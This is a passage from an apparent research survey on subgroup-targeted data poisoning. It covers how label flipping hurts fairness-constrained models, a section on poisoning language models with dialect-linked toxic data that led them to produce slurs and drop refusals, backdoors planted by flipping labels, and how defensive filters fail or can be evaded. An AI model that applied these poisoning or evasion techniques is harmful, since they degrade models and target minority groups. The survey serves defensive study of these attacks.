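| Clean data | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Random label flips | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Chosen examples, original labels | 87.6 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| Chosen examples, flips allowed | 84.8 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 68.3 |
| **Gap on test data (points)** | | | | |
| Clean data | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
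| Chosen examples, original labels | 26 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Chosen examples, flips allowed | 28 | 28 | 39 | 55 |

The constrained models lost two to three times as much accuracy as the unconstrained one. Under the two strictest limits, they also ended up less fair on new people than a model with no constraint. The largest drop in accuracy (22.5 points) came with the 1-point limit, not with exact fairness as Chang and colleagues say. The exactly fair model ended with the lowest accuracy, but its drop was smaller because it was less accurate to begin with.

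The most effective version of the attack placed most of its examples in the smallest subgroup, people in the smaller racial group with the positive label. This subgroup made up 7.2% of about 2,100 clean training examples, or roughly 150 people. The attacker added about 210 examples, so the subgroup could have had as many as 1.4 poisoned examples for each clean one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the attack works with only a few poisoned labels.

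The unconstrained model misclassified nearly all the poisoned examples, in effect ignoring them. The constrained models fitted more of them and made more mistakes on the clean data. Most of these mistakes were on the larger group, whereas the same poison harmed the smaller group more when the model had no constraint. An attacker who wants to worsen predictions for a minority may therefore do better against a model with no fairness constraint.

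Chang and colleagues call the larger group white, but they probably swapped the two labels. The group has 3,175 members, the same as the number of Black defendants in the analysis by ProPublica, the news organisation that published the data.

The way they prepared the data also helped the attacker. They kept the 60% of records that a classifier found easiest, which raised accuracy from about 67% to 94%, and put the rest in the attacker's pool. An example from that pool could therefore contradict the cleaned data even with its original label, much as an example with a flipped label would. But adding randomly chosen difficult examples did far less damage, so the attacker's choice still mattered.

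On UCI Adult, the smallest subgroup was women earning more than $50,000, who made up 2.6% of the training data. When the attacker could flip labels, accuracy under the 1-point fairness limit fell from 93.8% to 80.9%, about the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Without a fairness constraint, it fell from 94.3% to 89.3%. When the attacker had to keep the original labels, accuracy fell by no more than 3.4 points at any limit.

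### How much bias is unavoidable

A better learning algorithm can't always prevent this damage. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study an attacker who can replace a random share b of the training examples with anything, including false features and false group membership. Let w be the smaller group's share of the population. They prove that for any learning algorithm, there is some problem on which, at least half the time, the attacker increases the demographic parity gap by at least

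min(b/(2w), 1)

while the model remains as accurate as the best one available. With b = 1%, this comes to:

| Smaller group's share (w) | Minimum increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 2% | 25 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points |

Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker controls the same share of it. A similar bound applies to the gap between the groups when only people who merit the favourable prediction are counted. It depends on how many such people the smaller group contains, which is an even smaller number.

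The proofs construct two situations that the learner can't tell apart. In the simplest proof, everyone is easy to classify except two rare types of people, X and Y. In one situation, people of type X belong to the minority and merit the favourable prediction, while people of type Y belong to the majority and don't. In the other, the types are reversed. The attacker adds X and Y examples with the group and label they would have in the other situation, until both versions are equally common. The learner then receives the same data either way, so whichever model it picks will be wrong in one of the two situations. Confusing X and Y changes few predictions overall, but some of them are for members of the minority, and a few changed predictions make a large difference to the rate in a small group.

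Konstantinov and Lampert built these problems to be hard and gave the learner only two models to choose from. The attacker may achieve much less on an easier problem. For example, a model that approves everybody has no demographic parity gap, whatever the attacker does. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the finding by Rose and colleagues that a group's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that two natural kinds of learning algorithm, given enough data, keep the damage within a constant factor of these minimums.

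They contrast their work with a 2022 paper by Jo, Sohn and Lee on how an attacker can force a fair learner to adopt one particular model. That attacker can choose which examples to corrupt but change only their labels and group membership.

### Dialect in language models

In a 2025 experiment, Abbas and colleagues paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers, without using a fairness constraint or flipping labels. They tested each model on prompts in the dialect and on the same prompts translated into standard American English. Across four models and six levels of poisoning, answers to the dialect prompts were more toxic in 21 of 24 cases. This difference between dialects was much more consistent than the effect of model size.

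| 200 poisoned and 15,000 clean examples | Toxicity, dialect prompts | Toxicity, standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 20.0 | 0.5 |

Some of this difference existed before the attack, since all four clean models already scored higher on the dialect prompts, some only slightly. The results show that the models linked toxic answers to the style of the prompts, but they can't show that speakers of this dialect are easier to target than anyone else, because the experiment has no comparison in which the toxic answers follow standard English prompts.

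The toxicity also spread beyond the dialect. Training on 200 poisoned examples and about 4,000 clean ones raised the smaller Llama model's toxicity score on standard English from 0.3 to 11.5. When Abbas and colleagues asked for racist content, the clean Llama models refused, but poisoned models produced racial slurs that weren't in the poisoned data.

Toxicity scores can miss stereotypes in polite language, so Abbas and colleagues had GPT-4o look for ten stereotypes about Black people in the answers. It found them in up to 72% of the larger Llama model's answers. For Qwen, the figure stayed between 32% and 42% at every level of poisoning, with no clear upward trend. The results for Qwen and Mistral include no figures for the clean models, so they don't show how much of the stereotyping the poisoning caused. GPT-4o had also written the poisoned examples, which may have made it more likely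 to recognise the same stereotypes in the answers.

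## Detecting and removing the poisoned labels

Many defences delete training examples that don't fit the rest of the data. This works when most labels in each part of the data are right, because the wrong ones stand out. But an attacker can concentrate the flipped labels in one group. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones there and the model learns the wrong label for the group, the clean examples are the ones that don't fit.

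### Filters that look for high loss

TRIM filters out training examples with high loss. The developer guesses the number of poisoned examples, trains a model, sets aside that many examples with the highest loss, and retrains on the rest. The developer repeats the last two steps until the set of excluded examples stops changing.

Jagielski and colleagues show how TRIM can fail, using a synthetic dataset with three groups of 20 examples. The attacker adds 30 wrongly labelled examples to one group (r = 1.5), and a logistic regression model starts to favour the wrong label there. The group's clean examples then have a high loss, so TRIM removes them and keeps the poison, which makes the damage worse. TRIM removes 30 examples, so it could discard all 20 clean ones.

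SEVER uses gradients instead of loss, removing the examples that bias them most, and it failed in a similar way. Jagielski and colleagues also tested both defences on UTKFace, retraining only the last layer of VGG-16. The table shows target damage in percentage points for four of the most damaged clusters at each poison ratio, so a column doesn't track the same cluster across ratios.

| r | Defence | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
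|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13.0 |
| | TRIM | 1 | 12 | 3 | −7 | 2.3 |
| | SEVER | −2 | 13 | 8 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | None | 26 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 19.0 |
| | TRIM | 16 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 13.8 |
| | SEVER | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 2 | None | 48 | 31 | 29 | 24 | 33.0 |
| | TRIM | −2 | 6 | 19 | 26 | 12.3 |
| | SEVER | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues stress that these results are inconsistent, but on average both defences reduced the damage at every ratio. TRIM removed nearly all of it in two clusters where poison outnumbered clean examples two to one. The small model probably hadn't fully learned the wrong label there, so much of the poison still had a high loss. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine whether a filter deletes the wrong examples.

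The test favours the defences in two ways. Jagielski and colleagues gave them the exact number of poisoned examples, which a developer wouldn't know. They also picked the clusters with the most damage before any defence, so retraining without a defence might have produced some of the improvement. On IMDB at r = 2, TRIM didn't help when they retrained only the final parts of BERT, and reduced the damage by only about 8% when they retrained all its blocks.

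### Filters designed for backdoors

Activation clustering takes all the training examples with one label and splits their internal representations into two clusters, on the theory that the poison will form a small cluster of its own. Spectral signatures looks within each label for the direction in which the representations vary most, and removes the examples furthest along it. Jagielski and colleagues tried both on the most damaged cluster in each dataset:

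| Dataset | Defence | r | Poison found | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Activation clustering | 1 | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| UTKFace | Spectral signatures | 1 | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| IMDB | Activation clustering | 2 | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| IMDB | Spectral signatures | 2 | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

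On IMDB, spectral signatures removed no more of the poison than deleting 15% of the data at random would have, which is about 15%. On UTKFace, activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poisoned photographs, but it deleted about 1,800 photographs in total. Target damage fell by only 3.4 points, equivalent to about one test photograph.

The remaining damage can't have come from poison, because none was left. Jagielski and colleagues blame the loss of so much clean data, which also lowered accuracy outside the cluster by 3.8 points. Some of the original 22.2 points of damage may also have been due to chance, since this was the most damaged of 100 clusters.

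Filters can work very well when an attack leaves a visible pattern in the features. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) caught every poisoned example on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no false alarms, by flagging examples unusually close to their neighbours. This works because Beta Poisoning creates new examples by blending real ones, and the results bunch together. Label flipping uses real examples with ordinary spacing, so this method cannot detect it.

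### Features that never saw the labels

Activation clustering and spectral signatures usually take their representations from a model trained on the poisoned labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested whether this makes such filters fail. Their attacker plants a backdoor in CIFAR-10 by flipping 3% of the labels, without changing any images. The flips are concentrated, although this isn't a group attack. When the attacker wanted dogs with the trigger to be classified as cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips fell on dogs, or 28% of all the dogs in the training set.

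One test scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. With representations from the poisoned network, an image with a flipped label scored higher than a clean one 54.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 96.7% with DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the dataset's labels. The same network trained on clean labels reached 99.5%, so the poisoned network's poor result came from fitting the wrong labels.

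A second test compares each image with the average representation of every label and flags it if another label matches better than its own. Using DINOv2, this test discarded 2,082 clean images to find 90% of the flipped labels on dogs. Activation clustering on the poisoned network discarded 23,617, and spectral signatures failed to find 90% even after deleting half of every class. After the network was retrained on the images the second test kept, the backdoor still worked on 24% of dogs, down from 95%. In an easier case, where trucks were relabelled as deer, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%.

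Better features wouldn't help the neighbour test detect a group attack, because when most labels in a cluster are wrong, most of an example's neighbours are mislabelled too. Comparing examples with label averages seems more promising. The average for "truck" comes from all the trucks, so flipping the labels in one small cluster would barely shift it. But a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual truck could also be far from that average. The label-average test was also easier to evade. When an attacker chose flips specifically to evade it, it found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips.

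### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

A developer can also correct suspicious labels instead of deleting the examples. The defence in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold, the defence assigns that label to the example. The main experiments use a threshold of one half. With two labels, the most common label always reaches this threshold, so every example gets the majority label of its neighbours.

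The defence worked well against the paper's own attack, which flips the labels that raise overall error most. With 20% of the labels flipped, error after relabelling was close to the error on clean data for breast cancer records and spam, and slightly higher for handwritten digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the model slightly worse. These experiments used only 100 training examples, and an equally large trusted set to choose k.

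The same rule can make a concentrated attack worse, because it strengthens whichever label is more common in a group. Suppose a large group has 60% wrong labels, all the same and randomly mixed with the correct ones, and k = 9. An example takes the wrong label if at least five of its nine neighbours have it, which happens about 73% of the time. One round of relabelling therefore raises the share of wrong labels to about 73%, and further rounds raise it more. If only 40% of the labels are wrong, one round lowers the share to about 27%. The paper leaves attacks whose poisoned points work together to future work.

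The method can wrongly relabel small groups even without an attacker. Suppose five correctly labelled examples are surrounded by examples with another label. Each has at most four neighbours from its own group, so with k = 9 at least five of its neighbours have the other label, and the whole group is relabelled incorrectly. According to the paper, the method will relabel some correctly labelled examples where classes overlap, but this should affect both classes about equally. Overall accuracy may then hardly change, but a small group could still lose all its correct labels.

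### Removing whole clusters

Tavallali and colleagues defend against their own attack with a modified SRNN that gives each centroid a confidence radius and treats examples beyond the radius of their nearest centroid as suspicious. The defence needs a trusted validation set with correct labels, which in their experiments was 8% of the size of the training set.

1. The developer fits the SRNN to the poisoned data in the usual way, except that suspicious examples stop affecting the centroids' positions.
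2. Each radius changes to minimise the number of wrongly classified examples inside it, plus the number of examples outside it, plus a penalty for a larger radius. These two steps repeat until nothing improves.
3. The developer scores each cluster by how mixed its labels are. The score, called the Gini index, is the chance that two random draws from the cluster have different labels.
4. The developer tries cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.9. At each one, the developer deletes every cluster with a higher score, including all its examples, and refits the model. The cut-off with the lowest error on the trusted set wins.

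The radius provides little protection against this attack. The attacker flips the labels of a randomly chosen half of each cluster, plus one more, so flipped and clean examples lie at similar distances from the centroid. Once the centroid has the wrong label, the flipped examples count as correct, and the radius expands to include them.

Deleting mixed clusters probably removes most of the poison. An initially pure cluster of 100 examples scores about 0.5, well above the lowest cut-off, if the attacker flips 51 labels. But if the attacker flips 90, the cluster scores only 0.18 and survives every cut-off. The attacker can therefore evade this step by flipping about 1.8 times as many labels. Tavallali and colleagues tested the defence only against the attack that flips one more than half of a cluster's labels.

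They report in their introduction that the defence finds up to 80% of the malicious examples, but in their results section they give a figure of up to 70%, with a "true positive" ratio of 50% to 60%. They don't define this ratio. If it means the share of deleted examples that really had flipped labels, deleting whole attacked clusters would produce about the same ratio, because just over half of each attacked cluster is poisoned.

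That would mean discarding nearly one clean example for every flipped one, mostly from the group under attack. With no training examples left from that group, the model would give its members the label of some neighbouring cluster. This may still be better than learning the wrong label, and the defended model had lower test error than the other models in the main comparison. However, it improved on an ordinary SRNN by at most 2 to 3 points, and when the attacker used 60 centroids instead of 30, it sometimes only matched the best alternative.

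The trusted set may also be too small to protect minorities. With 10,000 training examples, the trusted set would have 800, about eight of them from a group with w = 1%. Even misclassifying all eight would raise validation error by only one percentage point, so the cut-off with the lowest overall error could easily be a bad one for the group.

### Helping minorities can help the attacker

Developers sometimes train models to pay more attention to small groups. If they have no record of who belongs to which group, they have to guess, often by looking for examples that are hard for the model to learn. *Like Oil and Water* shows that these methods also pick out poisoned examples.

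The main method in the paper's experiments, Just Train Twice, trains one model, finds the examples that model gets wrong, and repeats them 50 or 100 times in the training data for a second model. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the smallest group is water birds against a land background, which make up 1.2% of the data. During a subpopulation attack, the method picked out 94.6% of this group, 98.2% of the poison and only 4.8% of the examples in the large groups.

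The table compares attack success under the normal method and under a version that never repeats poison. For the subpopulation attack, success is the relative drop in accuracy on the attacked group. For the others, it is the share of test images on which the attack works.

| Dataset | Attack | Poison never repeated | Normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Subpopulation attack | 0.8% | 31.4% |
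| Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| Waterbirds | Correctly labelled poison aimed at five images | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| CelebA | Backdoor | 0.3% | 97.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the increase as 15 to 97 percentage points, but the results range from 6.7 to 97.4. The 6.7-point increase is weak evidence because it is only one extra success out of 15 (five images in each of three runs).

Repeating examples raises the effective poison ratio. In the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, the poison made up 2% of the training set, and the attacked group, land birds on land, made up about 70%. That gives r ≈ 0.03, a ratio that should have almost no effect. If the method repeats 98% of the poison and 5% of the group's clean examples 100 times each, the ratio rises to about 0.5.

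The method can still be worth using when only a little of the data is poisoned. In a subpopulation attack on CelebA with 1% poison, accuracy on the attacked group fell by 14.1%, compared with 0.1% under ordinary training, but accuracy on the worst-served group was 77.9%, compared with 45.0% under ordinary training. At 2% poison, accuracy on the attacked group fell by 46.8% and accuracy on the worst-served group was only 48.2%, so most of the benefit was gone.

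*Like Oil and Water* also offers a proof that methods based on loss can't separate poison from minorities. Suppose a model gives land birds on land the right label with 95% probability. If a copy of one has its label flipped, the model gives the new label only 5% probability, so the copy has a higher loss than any correctly labeled group the model gets right more than 5% of the time. The proof assumes that every correctly labeled group exceeds this threshold, so its first step largely restates the assumption. It also applies only when there is too little poison to change what the model learns.

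### Filters can remove minorities

The same paper tested the reverse conflict with EPIc, a defence that removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. EPIc removed the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison and kept most of the large groups. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points lower than with a version that never removed minority examples. The largest drop was on CelebA, from 54.8% to 40.5%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%.

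For the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, the drop from 59.1% to 55.3% could be variation between training runs. The attack itself had almost no effect with EPIc in place. But similar attacks on CelebA had almost no effect on ordinary training either, so this result is weak evidence about whether EPIc can stop a strong group attack.

Combining the two approaches didn't resolve the conflict. When the researchers used EPIc to stop Just Train Twice from repeating suspected poison, keeping backdoor success below 1% lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by more than 35 points.

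A similar problem occurs in privacy research. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter that removes examples whose presence in the training data is easy to detect. On a coloured version of MNIST, the filter removed minority examples more often than majority ones, and accuracy fell more for the minority groups. The paper describes this as partly unavoidable, because the filter has to target memorised examples and models memorise minority examples more.

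### Defences that rely on reports from clients

In federated learning, the server has no training examples to filter, so it has to judge the participants, known as clients. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, give less influence to clients whose models treat groups unequally. Each client reports a gap between 0 and 1, based on how often people who merit the favourable prediction get it in each group. Its weight is proportional to

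c − gap

where c is slightly above 1. With c = 1.01, a client with a gap of 0.85 and two clients with gaps of 0.30 would get weights of about 10%, 45% and 45%, instead of a third each.

The defense works only if the attacker reports the gap honestly. If the first client reports 0.30, it gets its full third. Trivedi and colleagues state this assumption, and found that the defense gave no protection when the honest clients were already unfair.

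*AntiFLipper* (2025) is a defence against label flipping in federated learning that needs no trusted data on the server. It works less well when attackers falsify their reports and clients have very different mixes of labels. No one has published results for either defence against the cluster attacks of Jagielski or Tavallali and their colleagues, and few researchers seem to have tested any defence from 2025 or 2026 against group attacks.

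### Trusted labels and human review

The theorem that locally dependent learners can't resist group attacks applies only when the learner decides each group separately and the defence is automatic and uses no outside information. For example, a single trusted label from a pure group would settle a tie between its clean and poisoned labels. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully labelled validation set, and add that the developer has to know which groups an attacker might target.

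*FR-Train* (2020) uses trusted data to train a second model alongside the classifier. The second model learns to distinguish training examples paired with the classifier's predicted labels from trusted examples paired with their correct labels. The classifier learns to make this difficult, which pushes its predictions towards agreement with the trusted labels. The method also includes a fairness goal, and pursuing both goals together worked better than pursuing one after the other. If no trusted set exists, the paper suggests paying several people to label each example and taking the majority answer.

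A trusted set drawn at random will contain few members of small groups. *Like Oil and Water* notes that some recent defences rely on 10 to 1,000 clean examples. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, so a random sample of 1,000 photographs would include about nine. A developer who knows the groups can collect more examples from the small ones, although the paper warns that finding enough clean minority examples may be hard.

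Measuring error separately for each group makes an attack much easier to notice. Suppose accuracy is 90% both overall and on a group that makes up 1% of the data, and an attack lowers the group's accuracy to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, which takes about 40,000 test examples to detect at two standard deviations. By the same rough standard, detecting the fall within the group takes about 11 examples from that group. A developer who checks 100 groups this way should expect a few false alarms.

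Human reviewers can also check labels cluster by cluster. Suppose a training set has 100 pure clusters of 100 examples, and an attacker flips 51 labels in one of them. If reviewers check five random examples from each cluster, they have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one flipped label. They should find two or three, which would be alarming in a sample of five from one cluster, even though so few errors would seem harmless across all 500 checks.

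Manual review works for photographs, where a person can see that a truck has been labeled as a deer, but nobody can check a person's income by reading the rest of their census record. The reviewers' clusters also have to resemble the attacker's. Clustering on features from a model trained without the labels would at least prevent the poisoned labels from distorting the clusters.

If a developer discovers only after training that a model fails on a group, *Delta-Influence* (2024) offers a way to trace the cause from one misclassified test example. It estimates how much each training example influences the prediction, then changes the test example's label, transforms its image, and looks for training examples whose influence changes sharply. The developer can then use an unlearning method to remove those examples' effect from the model. One misclassified group member might be enough to start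 the search in a group attack, but someone must first know that the prediction is wrong.
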